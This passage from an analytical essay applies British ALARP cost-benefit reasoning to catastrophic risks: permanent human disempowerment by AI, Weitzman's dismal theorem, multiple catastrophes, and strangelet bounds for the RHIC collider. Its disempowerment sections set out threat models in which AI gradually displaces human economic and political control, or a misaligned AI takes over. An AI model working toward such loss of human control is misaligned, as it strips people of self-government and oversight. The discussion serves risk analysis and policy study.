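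## Permanent disempowerment, a harm without deaths to count

Every calculation so far has measured a catastrophe by the number of people it would kill. Permanent disempowerment might kill nobody, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says people could even prosper under it. Delegating decisions to AI is not permanent disempowerment on its own, because people may still be able to take the decisions back.

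*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how this could happen without any AI system rebelling or anyone planning it. A follow-up essay, *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, summarises the core argument that economies, states and cultures serve people mostly because they need people. That reason disappears if AI makes human thought and labour unnecessary.

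### How people could lose control gradually

The process starts in the economy. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* illustrates it with a company that makes hammers. The owner has known the staff for years and does not want to dismiss them. But a competitor buys robots and customers want the cheapest hammers, so the owner has to buy robots too or close. Once every company has done the same, most people earn no wages. Employers no longer have to keep workers content, and people with little money have less influence over what companies produce.

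Governments currently need citizens to pay taxes and fight wars. Kulveit told CBS News that states would be less likely to stay democratic if they stopped needing their citizens. He compared them to oil states, which tend to be authoritarian because they do not rely on most of their people for revenue. A government with automated police and soldiers would also not have to worry about people refusing its orders.

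Culture has a similar safeguard. Until now, a set of beliefs that left its followers unable to work or feed themselves has tended to die out with them. If AI did the work and produced most of what people read and watched, such beliefs could spread without that check.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these changes reinforce one another. Economic power shapes politics and culture, and cultural change affects how people vote and spend. People who lost their wages might turn to the state for help just as it stopped needing them.

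The loss could be hard to notice. Benjamin Boudreaux and Alvin Moon of RAND, a research organisation, modelled how AI could erode human agency. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux describes three mechanisms. Organisations may remove people from a decision by automating it, AI systems may in effect become members of the group that decides, or an AI system may choose which options people see. He considers the third mechanism the most subtle, because people would not know about the options the system had left out.

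Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people lose influence compared with AI, but their quality of life need not fall. In absolute disempowerment, they may be unable to get what they need to survive, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

### A risk of death of zero

If the balancing test counts only deaths, it gives no weight to relative disempowerment. Expected deaths are zero, so the calculated benefit of any safeguard is also zero, even with a disproportion factor of a million. The tolerability of risk framework has the same gap. A technology with a 50% chance each year of peacefully ending human control would count as broadly acceptable, because nobody's annual risk of death would rise.

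Britain's main safety statute may also not cover permanent disempowerment. It requires employers to protect the public from risks to "their health or safety", and losing influence over the future is not obviously a risk to either. Parliament would probably have to pass new legislation before a regulator could apply the ALARP test to disempowerment.

Absolute disempowerment fits the test better because it could kill people, though perhaps decades after the decisions that caused it.

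### Counting disempowerment as extinction

The simplest solution is to treat the two harms as equal. AI Impacts put them in the same survey question, and Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, covers both. *Not all extinctions are equal* applies that definition to a totalitarian regime that could never fall. If eight billion disempowered people count as eight billion deaths, the spending limit for a safeguard that removes a one in a million risk is £107 billion with a disproportion factor of ten, the same as for extinction.

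Outcomes in the same category can differ in severity. A broken finger and a lost leg are both injuries, but losing a leg is much worse. AI Impacts' question combined extinction with permanent disempowerment and did not ask respondents to compare them.

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) comes closer to a claim about the size of the harm. It describes both extinction and a takeover by misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers did not intend) as futures of roughly zero value. This would justify giving such a takeover the same weight as extinction, but it would not justify that weight for every way of losing control.

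The philosopher Nick Bostrom also divided outcomes into two groups when he proposed "Maxipok", the rule of thumb that people should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects the rule because many other ways of improving the long-term future may do as much good in expectation. If futures that avoid catastrophe can differ that much in value, futures that include one may differ too.

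### Counting it as an injury

Another approach is to value disempowerment as a fraction of a life, as HSE already does with injuries. The checklist's figure for a permanent injury is about 15% of its figure for a death. HSE describes this category more mildly than its name implies, as an injury that leaves some recurring pain and permanently restricts a person's leisure and possibly their work.

Suppose disempowerment harms each person 10% as much as death would, a loss valued at £133,680. For eight billion people, the harm is about £1,070 trillion, equal to that of 800 million deaths. A measure that lowers the probability of disempowerment by one in a million is worth about £1.07 billion, and a factor of ten raises the spending limit to £10.7 billion. With the same factor, the limit for a measure that lowers the probability by one in a thousand is £10.7 trillion.

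The 10% is only an illustration, but someone could also get it by counting expected deaths. If disempowerment were harmless in itself but had a 10% chance of eventually leading to everyone's death, the expected deaths would also be 800 million.

HSE's injury values are a poor guide to the right percentage because they include lost output and medical costs as well as the human cost. A prosperous society run by AI might produce more than before and have no extra medical costs, leaving only the human cost.

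Surveys of what people would pay to avoid disempowerment might not help much either. Most people have very little influence over humanity's future now. *Levels of Doom* observes that many feel both disempowered and OK, so they might pay little to avoid a change they would hardly notice. But people share the ability to remove a bad government or change course, and adding up what each person would miss in daily life could leave out most of its value. Boudreaux calls agency the capacity that lets people pursue everything else they value. If he is right, a price based on present comfort would be far too low.

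The calculation also gives a strange result when it includes later generations. If each generation has eight billion people and each person loses 10% of a life, the undiscounted loss over ten generations equals eight billion deaths. With an eleventh generation, disempowerment would count as worse than extinction, unless the calculation also included the people whom extinction would prevent from being born.

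### Better or worse than extinction

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that some disempowered futures would be much better than extinction. People treat farm animals badly because they profit from them, but a superintelligent AI would have no use for humans and so would lack that motive for mistreating them. Once it was powerful enough, keeping humans alive and comfortable would take almost none of its resources, so even a slight concern for their welfare might be enough for it to do so.

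The same essay nevertheless describes this future as an enormous loss. It estimates that humanity's descendants could reach about four billion galaxies, and predicts that AI will take nearly all of them. Even if two people agreed on every fact about this outcome, one who cares mainly about the people alive today might value the loss at close to 0% of a life, while one who cares mainly about those galaxies would consider it nearly as bad as extinction and choose a value close to 100%.

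Commenters on the essay doubt that such an arrangement would last. One calls it a very fragile equilibrium, in which AI systems that valued humans slightly less would let them die out. Another notes that a billionaire could give a stranger a few dollars without noticing, but usually does not. These are good reasons to add some risk of extinction to the estimate, but they are not evidence of how bad a stable and comfortable version would be.

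Some people think giving up control could be an improvement. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that refusing to hand control to AI that shared human interests could be "a grave mistake". On that view, a safeguard that kept people in charge might have a negative benefit. Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, adapted from a lecture by an OpenAI employee speaking for himself, rejects even a future in which the machines are kind. It compares people in that future to passengers in a very nice car who have no say in where it goes, and argues that the right to choose one's own path does not depend on being the cleverest.

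Other disempowered futures could be worse than extinction. A permanent tyranny might keep people alive in misery, and grouping it with extinction would understate the harm. Health economists rate some states of health as worse than death. British researchers long scored EQ-5D, a health questionnaire, on a scale where full health is 1, death is 0 and the worst state is about −0.59. A lifetime in that state instead of full health would count as a loss of 159% of a life.

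### The value of being able to turn back

Irreversibility can itself be a reason against an action. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area. Building destroys the chance to decide later with better information. They argued that even someone indifferent to risk should count the loss of that chance's value, called option value, against building.

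Suppose a government could permanently hand its economic planning to an AI system. Doing so now would bring £10 trillion in benefits over ten years. After that, there is an 80% chance of a further £50 trillion in benefits and a 20% chance that the system stops serving people, causing a £100 trillion loss. The expected gain is 10 + 40 − 20, or £30 trillion, so the handover passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

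If the government would know after ten years which case it was in, it could wait and hand over only in the good case. It would give up the first £10 trillion but expect to gain 80% of £50 trillion, or £40 trillion, which is £10 trillion more than it would expect from an irreversible handover now. If it could hand over now and reverse the decision after ten years, it would expect £50 trillion. A safeguard that kept the handover reversible, such as trained staff who could take over again, would therefore add £20 trillion to the expected value of handing over now, even before applying a disproportion factor.

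This argument still requires putting a value on disempowerment. The £20 trillion is 20% of the £100 trillion loss, and someone who put the loss at £5 trillion would pay only £1 trillion for reversibility.

Option value also depends on people noticing in time that they are losing control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a gradual process would let people understand the problem as it developed and respond much better than they could today. Boudreaux is less hopeful because there may be no clear moment when people lose control. He suggests tracking how often people override an AI system's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the system makes. These measurements could have a high option value at a modest cost.

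Sunstein applied the economists' reasoning to regulation in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He argued that regulators should sometimes pay to keep options open, but warned that precautions can be irreversible too, since a company cannot recover money it has sunk into new equipment. He later distinguished option value from another sense of "irreversible", the loss of something unique that no amount of money can replace. Self-government may be such a thing, which is a reason to distrust the percentages above, though it doesn't tell us what better ones would be.

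### Objections to the mechanism

Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) doubts that humans were ever in control and finds no real argument that AI systems would collude against them. It argues that society rarely unites to exploit a lone individual, even though that person has almost no bargaining power against everyone else. AI systems in China and America also seem unlikely to cooperate much, so the post expects checks and balances to last.

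But the hammer maker's staff lose their jobs because of competition between companies, not collusion. Hyperdimensional also has a fair answer to the point about control. Nobody controls the world centrally, but no other species seriously competes with humans for its resources, and that could change.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* has a stronger objection. Even if wages disappeared, some people would still own companies and other assets, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. Heads of government and of AI companies would keep their formal powers, and could ask truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control. The likely result is extreme power for a few people. The author guesses that, without misaligned AI, everyone being disempowered is about a tenth as likely as either this concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

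Defenders of the original argument reply that leaders might give up control knowingly. A leader could accept a century of wealth in return for letting AI take over afterwards, and those who refused might lose out to rivals who accepted. This is possible, but it does not explain why a small group of powerful, well-advised people could not agree to stop.

The objection matters more for predicting who would hold power than for valuing the harm. If 10,000 people kept control and everyone else lost it permanently, the total in the 10% example would fall by about a millionth.

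Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the original account for including only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects people to react to what they think is coming, just as depositors who expect a sound bank to fail can make it fail. He thinks major social conflict could change the outcome. He is right that the original account leaves too little room for resistance. But strikes and tax revolts work because employers and states need people, so resistance would have to come before AI had removed most of that leverage. A violent conflict would also cause deaths, which can be counted in the ALARP test.

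### Setting a factor without an agreed unit

Even if a regulator set a disproportion factor of ten for disempowerment, the spending limit would still depend on what share of a life each person loses. The table applies that factor to a safeguard that removes a one-in-a-million risk of disempowering eight billion people.

| Loss per person, as a share of a life | Equivalent deaths | Spending limit |
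|---|---|---|
| 0% (only deaths count) | 0 | £0 |
| 10% | 800 million | £10.7 billion |
| 15.5% (HSE's permanent injury) | 1.24 billion | £16.6 billion |
| 100% (equal to extinction) | 8 billion | £107 billion |
| 159% (worst EQ-5D state) | 12.8 billion | £170 billion |

A factor of ten with a 10% loss gives the same limit as a factor of one with a 100% loss. Two people who agree on the factor could therefore still disagree tenfold about the limit, and either could adjust the factor to get the limit they wanted.

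HSE's margin for uncertain inputs is meant for uncertain facts, such as how often a plant will explode, so it does not resolve this. More evidence about AI would not settle how much self-government is worth compared with staying alive. If the margin were applied anyway, and the loss could be anywhere from 10% to 100%, an operator who assumed 10% would need a cost-benefit ratio of at least 100, instead of ten, to have compelling grounds for refusal.

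Some decisions do not depend on choosing an exact percentage. If the safeguard cost £5 billion, it would be compulsory for any loss above about 5% of a life. If it cost £200 billion, the dutyholder could refuse it even at the highest loss in the table. At £50 billion, it would become compulsory at about 47%, so someone who chose 10% and someone who equated disempowerment with extinction would reach opposite conclusions.

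HSE could base its injury values on accident costs and road safety research. But for disempowerment, a legislature would have to choose the percentage itself, partly on behalf of people in other countries and future generations. Until it did, regulators could use a disproportion factor to settle only the cases where every plausible percentage led to the same decision.

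## Weitzman's dismal theorem and unlimited willingness to pay

In Jones's model, no finite disproportion factor could justify spending everything, partly because he gave survival a finite value. The economist Martin Weitzman derived a much more extreme result, which he called the dismal theorem, from fairly standard economic assumptions in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). If losses have no known limit and people have little evidence about the worst outcomes, the expected value of insurance against disaster can exceed any finite number. This is the best-known formal argument for letting the harm in the balancing test grow without limit.

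### From climate sensitivity to an infinite price

Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in average temperature after the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles. Weitzman combined 22 published estimates and got about a 5% chance that it is above 7°C and a 1% chance that it is above 10°C. Warming could also release methane and carbon dioxide from thawing soils. Roughly allowing for this, he put the chance of a rise above 10°C at 5% and above 20°C at 1%. He called these numbers "wildly uncertain", but the theorem requires only that past experience cannot rule out extreme values.

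His model compares the present with a future about two centuries away. Consumption is 1 today and C in the future, after climate damage. He asks how much people today would give up for one extra unit of future consumption that they would receive whatever happened:

price = β × the average of C^(−η) over all possible futures.

Here β discounts the future, and η measures aversion to risk. C^(−η) is the value of an extra unit of consumption to people who consume C. If η is 2, as in Jones's model, this value quadruples when consumption halves. The guaranteed unit works like insurance because it is worth most in the futures where people have almost nothing.

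Suppose the logarithm of C follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s. The price is then finite:

price = β × e^(−ημ + η²s²/2).

But nobody knows s, the spread of possible outcomes, so we have to estimate it from a limited number of observations and then average over all its possible values. Very large values are improbable, but the data never rule them out. Averaging bell curves of different widths produces a Student's t-distribution, which looks like a bell curve in the middle but has fat tails. The price is infinite under this distribution because the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially.

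Willingness to pay is unlimited because, as disasters get larger, the value of an extra unit of consumption to the survivors rises faster than the probability of the disaster falls. With more data, the rise in value overtakes the fall in probability only at larger disasters, but no finite amount of data prevents it. Weitzman shows that the result doesn't depend on starting with a bell curve. It also holds at any ordinary discount rate, so he thought climate economists' long argument about discounting might be secondary.

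### A thin tail and a fat one

The numbers below are invented to illustrate how fast the value of an extra unit rises compared with how fast the probability of disaster falls, with η equal to 2. The disaster in each row leaves people with a tenth as much as the one in the row above. Each disaster adds to the price an amount equal to its probability times the value of an extra unit.

| Consumption left | Value of an extra unit | Thin tail: probability | Thin tail: added to price | Fat tail: probability | Fat tail: added to price |
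|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | 1 in 1 million | 0.01 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 million | 1 in 100 billion | 0.00001 | 1 in 59 million | 0.02 |
| 1/10,000 | 100 million | 1 in 10¹⁸ | almost 0 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.1 |
| 1/100,000 | 10 billion | 1 in 10²⁷ | almost 0 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 1 trillion | 1 in 10³⁸ | almost 0 | 1 in 60 billion | 17 |

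With the thin tail, all the disasters together add about 0.11 to the price, however far the table continues. With the fat tail, the amounts shrink at first and then grow, and four rows further down a single disaster would add 10 million.

The two distributions are practically identical in the first two rows, so nobody could tell them apart from experience of disasters that happen more often than once in a million trials. An analyst who ignored rarer disasters would also wrongly conclude that they hardly matter. Weitzman criticises economists for cutting off improbable outcomes in this way.

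### The parameter that keeps the answer finite

Weitzman kept the price finite by assuming that people die if their consumption falls below some level D, and stopping the calculation there. D depends on λ, which he called a "VSL-like parameter" after the value of a statistical life. λ is the rate at which people would trade consumption for a small reduction in the risk of death. When η is 2, D = 1 ÷ (1 + λ), so the more people value survival, the lower D is.

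Weitzman took λ to be about 100 times annual consumption for one person's life. He thought λ for a climate catastrophe should represent something like the value of civilisation, or even of life on Earth, and would presumably be much higher. He used 1,000 as an example and hoped, at best, to be accurate to within a factor of ten.

In the invented example, a λ of 100 stops the calculation at the second row, so the disasters add about 0.11 to the price with either tail. With the fat tail, the disasters add about 0.13 if λ is 1,000 and about 23 if it is a million. The formal theorem is that the price grows without limit as λ does.

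Weitzman also calculated how much people would pay to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ended all life. With λ at 1,000 and η at 2, they would give up about 83% of their consumption. His equations imply a simple formula for this case, where p is the probability:

share of consumption = pλ ÷ (1 + pλ).

The table applies the formula to other values, including the 180 years of consumption that Jones used for a life.

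| λ | To avoid a 0.5% risk | To avoid a one-in-a-million risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 0.01% |
| 180 | 47% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 1% |
| 1 million | 99.98% | 50% |

British regulators debate disproportion factors between one and ten, but plausible values of λ vary more than tenfold. As in Jones's model, valuing survival more highly has the same effect as using a larger disproportion factor, so raising λ from 100 to 10,000 is equivalent to applying a disproportion factor of 100.

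The share stays below 100% for any finite λ, and nobody can pay more than they have. Weitzman added that even a share approaching 100% would not mean society should spend all its consumption on preventing climate change.

### Nordhaus's conditions

The climate economist William Nordhaus agreed that Weitzman had made an important point about choosing probability distributions, but argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. A later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), gives two conditions: utility must fall without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the probability of very low consumption must fall too slowly to offset the drop in utility.

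His simplified version shows that a fat tail alone does not make expected utility infinite. He assumes that, near zero, the probability of consumption c is proportional to c^k, so a lower k means a fatter tail. Expected utility is finite if 2 + k − η is above zero. For example, it is finite when η is 2.5 and k is 1.5, but infinite when η is 3.5 and k is 1.

Nordhaus says that the expected value of an extra unit, the quantity in Weitzman's theorem, is also finite in the first case. This appears to be a mistake, because his own condition requires 1 + k − η to be above zero, and here it is exactly zero, so the value is infinite. Nordhaus also applies the fat tail to consumption, while Weitzman applies it to the logarithm of consumption. Weitzman's choice makes near-total losses far more likely.

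Nordhaus's best objection is to the first condition. Suppose a killer asteroid might hit the Earth, and that deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. If utility falls without limit, society should pay however small the chance of a collision, even 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus finds this unrealistic, and would treat near-zero consumption as "extremely but not infinitely undesirable", much as health economists put a finite value on preventing a death.

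Once the loss has a limit, the usual arithmetic works again. If extinction is as bad as 8 billion deaths at the American value of $10 million each, the loss is $80,000 trillion. It is then worth spending $10 trillion to deflect the asteroid if the chance of a collision is at least 1 in 8,000. With a disproportion factor of ten, a dutyholder would have to pay if the chance was at least 1 in 80,000, but could refuse if it was 1 in a million.

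Nordhaus also doubted that the tail is fat enough in practice. He argued that evidence about ancient climates gives a secure, though fairly high, upper limit on climate sensitivity. In two databases of past economic disasters, he found that the falls in consumption were not extreme enough for the theorem to apply. These databases provide little evidence about extinction, because every country in them had survivors to keep the records.

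Weitzman had already answered an earlier version of these criticisms in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He wrote that he cared more about his basic ideas than about the mathematical form he had chosen for them. He also pointed out that Nordhaus used the same family of utility functions in all his own models. If these functions give absurd results for remote disasters, Nordhaus's climate results may depend on a questionable assumption too.

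This is a fair criticism of Nordhaus's models, but it doesn't show that any loss is infinite. Weitzman gives a more persuasive reply in his original paper, where he accepts that adding a limit removes the infinity. The answer is then finite, but it may be very large, and it depends on a limit nobody knows how to set.

The same difficulty affects estimates of damage. Economists often estimate the consumption lost to warming with a formula based on the square of the temperature rise. Weitzman preferred an exponential version, which gives almost the same result for small rises. If both formulas give a 2% loss at 2.5°C, the usual formula leaves 43% of consumption at 20°C, while the exponential one leaves 27%. Economists could not use evidence from mild warming to tell which formula is right.

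### Several catastrophes at once

Weitzman analysed one catastrophe at a time. Martin and Pindyck's *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) shows that this can give the wrong answer even when every loss is finite, because paying to avert one catastrophe leaves less money to avert the others.

In their simplest example, society faces two catastrophes, each of which will certainly halve future consumption. With η at 2, people would pay 33% of their consumption, now and in the future, to avert one if it were the only threat. They would pay 40% if the other was also going to happen, because they would be poorer and would value their remaining consumption more. But they would pay only 60% to avert both, which is less than the 80% obtained by adding the two separate 40% payments.

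Suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each measure passes a cost-benefit test on its own, since 35% is less than 40%. Utility is negative in this model, so a number closer to zero is better.

| Policy | Consumption left, today and in the future | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 100%, then 25% | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 65%, then 32.5% | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 42%, then 42% | −4.73 |

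Averting only one catastrophe is best, because after paying to avert the first, people would give up only 33% of what remained to avert the second, which is less than averting it would cost.

Choosing the best measure first and then considering the others doesn't always work either. In another example with three catastrophes, averting all three is better than averting only the one that is most attractive to avert alone, but the best policy is to avert only the other two.

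Martin and Pindyck also apply their method to seven real threats, including a virus, climate change and nuclear terrorism, using rough estimates. Considered separately, each threat would be worth the cost of averting. When all seven are considered together, society should not avert climate change or earthquakes if η is 2. If η is 4, it should avert climate change but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. They regard the numbers as largely illustrative, and their list does not include AI.

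A disproportion factor can make the problem worse when the whole of society pays. Suppose each measure in the two-catastrophe example cost 80% of consumption. That is only twice the 40% benefit it would bring on its own, so a factor of ten would make both measures compulsory. Together they would leave people with 4% of their consumption, and welfare would fall to −50, ten times worse than doing nothing. The ALARP test is applied to the sacrifice required for a single measure, so it has no obvious way to prevent this.

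The method requires finite losses and excludes tails fat enough to make expected utility infinite. If averting either of two catastrophes justified any finite cost, comparing the benefits could not show which to avert when society could afford to avert only one.

### Applying the theorem to extinction by AI

Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" with pandemics, asteroids and nuclear proliferation as catastrophes that might be comparable with climate change. He felt that none of them was nearly as critical as climate change, though he admitted that this might be little more than intuition. His test was how much people already know about a risk. Astronomers know enough about asteroid orbits and past collisions to put a large impact at a very low probability. By that test, advanced AI looks more like climate change than like an asteroid, since there is no record of earlier cases.

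But ignorance about the probability of extinction does not produce an infinite result by itself. If experts consider a 1 in 10 chance and a 1 in 10,000 chance equally likely, the average is about 5%, and no amount of disagreement could push it above 100%. In Weitzman's theorem, people are uncertain about the size of the loss, which can keep growing as they consider worse cases. Extinction is a single outcome, so the loss would be infinite only if λ were infinite, which is an assumption about value rather than a result of the theorem.

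The guaranteed unit of consumption also makes less sense for extinction, because nobody would be left to consume it. It would be worth most to people who had survived with almost nothing. The theorem therefore fits some forms of permanent disempowerment better, such as one where AI-run businesses had outbid people for nearly all the land and energy.

Even someone who accepts an infinite loss cannot put it directly into the balancing test, because a regulator needs to know how much a safeguard reduces the expected loss. If the safeguard halves the probability of an infinite loss, the expected loss is still infinite, and the difference between two infinities is undefined. Nordhaus makes the related point that the theorem contains no policies. An asteroid might threaten an unlimited loss, but that would be no reason to spend money on deflection if nothing could deflect it.

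A regulator could avoid the subtraction by requiring any measure that made extinction less likely, whatever it cost, but some measures could themselves cause a catastrophe. Weitzman asked how the extreme risks of climate change compare with those of proposed remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. If a safeguard carries even a tiny chance of an infinite loss, the sacrifice is infinite, like the benefit, and the ratio of sacrifice to benefit is undefined.

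## Particle colliders and a speculative end of the world

In one case from particle physics, the alleged harm was the end of the world, but scientists could put an upper limit on its probability. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Walter Wagner, a reader of *Scientific American*, wrote to the magazine because he was worried that the collider might create black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but added that the collider might produce "strangelets", lumps of a new kind of matter. Although he called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", his comments set off a surge of media inquiries, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016).

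### How a strangelet could consume the Earth

Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. Strange matter would also contain a third, heavier kind, the strange quark. Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, list four conditions for a disaster:

- Strange matter is stable without the enormous pressure inside a neutron star.
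- Lumps small enough for a collider to make last long enough to come to rest.
- These lumps have a negative electric charge.
- Collisions between heavy nuclei can produce them.

A negative strangelet would attract and absorb a positively charged nucleus. It would then capture electrons until its charge was negative again, and absorb another nucleus. Three physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, estimated that this process could turn the Earth into a ball with a radius of about 100 metres (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999, *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*).

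Brookhaven's reviewers considered every condition unlikely. Nobody had found stable strange matter, and theory strongly favoured a positive charge, which would make a strangelet harmless. The collisions would also be so hot that making a strangelet in one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. Even if dangerous strangelets could exist, RHIC's chance of making a typical one in its lifetime was about 2 in 10³⁵ under one model.

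### What the Moon and stars rule out

Both groups also looked for evidence that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space that include heavy nuclei, have hit the Moon for billions of years. If such collisions easily made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would not exist in its present form.

Jaffe and colleagues estimated that iron nuclei have struck iron on the Moon about 10²⁸ times at the energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator. They divided this by a million because most strangelets would break up in the lunar soil before stopping. That leaves 10²² useful collisions, so the chance of a disaster per collision is unlikely to be much above 1 in 10²². RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, which gives a bound of 1 in 50 billion on the chance of a disaster over that period.

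The result depends on which natural collisions count as equivalent. Gold is much rarer than iron in cosmic rays, and high-energy cosmic rays are rarer than low-energy ones. If only gold nuclei at RHIC's full energy count, the Moon's survival gives no useful bound on the risk.

Dar and colleagues noticed another weakness in the argument from the Moon. Because the Moon is a stationary target, a strangelet created there might fly off at high speed and break up, whereas one created in RHIC's head-on collisions could emerge slowly enough to survive. They therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would end up in new stars and destroy them in explosions resembling supernovae. Since supernovae are rare, the chance of a disaster is at most about 1 in 10¹⁹ per collision, or 1 in 50 million over RHIC's ten years.

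This argument also has a gap, because a strangelet might last long enough to be dangerous at RHIC but decay before a star could form around it. The physicist Adrian Kent (2000) discusses possible flaws in both groups' bounds in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. He notes that these flaws do not affect the theoretical case for safety.

### Kent's expected deaths

Dar and colleagues concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that this is a mistake, because if the risk were as high as their bound allows, the collider would produce one dangerous strangelet in that time on average. He also criticises the first version of the Brookhaven review for describing a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The reviewers withdrew such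 remarks after he objected, and declined to say what level of risk was acceptable.

Kent calculated that a 1 in 50 million chance of killing 6 billion people means 120 expected deaths. He thought the US government would never have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. In his view, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone was at least as bad, so that bound alone could not justify starting the collider. Jaffe and colleagues' weakest bound from the Moon, excluding a case that gave no useful limit, was 1 in 100,000, which by the same calculation means 60,000 expected deaths.

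De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent has the better argument, since HSE multiplies probabilities by deaths in the same way when it assesses a chemical plant. Kent also claims only that a catastrophe is at least as bad as the same number of expected deaths, which requires no special weight for deaths that happen together.

Kent also looked for a threshold in existing policy. Under British guidance on radioactive waste, operators were expected to keep reducing risks until they fell below one in a million a year, for accidents that might typically kill about five people. Allowing the same number of expected deaths from extinction limits its probability to about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year. If the loss includes 10¹⁷ future lives, the limit becomes 1 in 10²². Even the limit of 1 in 10¹⁵ is about a thousand times stricter than the one obtained earlier by extending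 HSE's criterion for major accidents.

The one precedent for a much looser limit came from Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project. He reportedly said he would have stopped the first tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million. According to the same report, the calculated risk was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who worked on the project, later suggested that Compton had invented the number. Some officials at Brookhaven and CERN considered comparing collider risks with the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, about one in a billion a year. Kent rejected this comparison too, because the existence of a risk people can't avoid doesn't justify imposing another that they can.

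### HSE's checklist applied to RHIC

The table applies HSE's 2003 value of a life and a disproportion factor of ten to the bounds. The spending limits extend Kent's calculation and assume that a safeguard would remove the entire risk.

| Natural evidence | Bound over ten years | Maximum expected deaths | Spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, iron at lower energy | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 | £1.6 million |
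| Stars | 1 in 50 million | 120 | £1.6 billion |
| Moon, gold at lower energy | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 | £160 billion |
| Moon, iron at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 | £802 billion |

The only certain safeguard was not to run RHIC. HSE counts lost production as part of the sacrifice, but the collider produced knowledge, which has no market price. The money already spent building it was not part of the sacrifice, because closing the collider would not recover it.

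Construction costs give a rough idea of what governments will pay for such research. The law professor Eric Johnson puts the hardware for CERN's much larger machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at about $10 billion or more, and his paper *The Black Hole Case* (2009) also cites a court affidavit that gives $5.84 billion. At either cost, a machine as expensive as the LHC could go ahead with a spending limit of £1.6 billion, but not with one of £160 billion or £802 billion. RHIC could not go ahead at the two higher limits either, unless its research was worth many times the LHC's price.

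The American judge Richard Posner analysed RHIC in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. Johnson reports that Posner concluded from a cost-benefit analysis that the collider was probably not worth the risk. If Posner was right, RHIC failed the cost-benefit test even without a disproportion factor.

Even if the research was valuable enough to pass Posner's test, a disproportion factor could reverse the result. Under the bound derived from the stars, RHIC would cause up to 12 expected deaths a year, valued at £16 million. Suppose the research was worth £100 million a year more than the collider cost to run. RHIC would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, but a factor of ten would weight the deaths at £160 million, and the laboratory would have to close the collider.

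Another feared disaster shows that almost any cost of preventing extinction can be grossly disproportionate if the risk is small enough. Some physicists had speculated that a violent collision could tip empty space into a different state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything. But cosmic rays have collided so often in the part of the universe that could have affected us, without this happening, that the chance of RHIC causing it was below about 2 in 10²⁶. With 6 billion lives at stake and a disproportion factor of ten, the limit on spending to prevent it is less than a millionth of a penny. Counting Kent's 10¹⁷ future lives raises the limit to about 3p.

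### An upper bound is not an estimate

Kent's figure of 120 expected deaths is an upper bound. It reflects the highest probability of disaster that the star evidence leaves open, not an estimate of how likely the disaster is. The evidence is also consistent with no expected deaths, and Kent accepts that the risk is exactly zero if current theory is right.

Such a bound can be much higher than the true risk. Suppose cosmic rays would have made an average of one dangerous strangelet on the Moon since it formed. The Moon would still have had about a 37% chance of surviving. Its survival is therefore consistent with that rate as well as with a rate of zero, so the bound has to allow for both.

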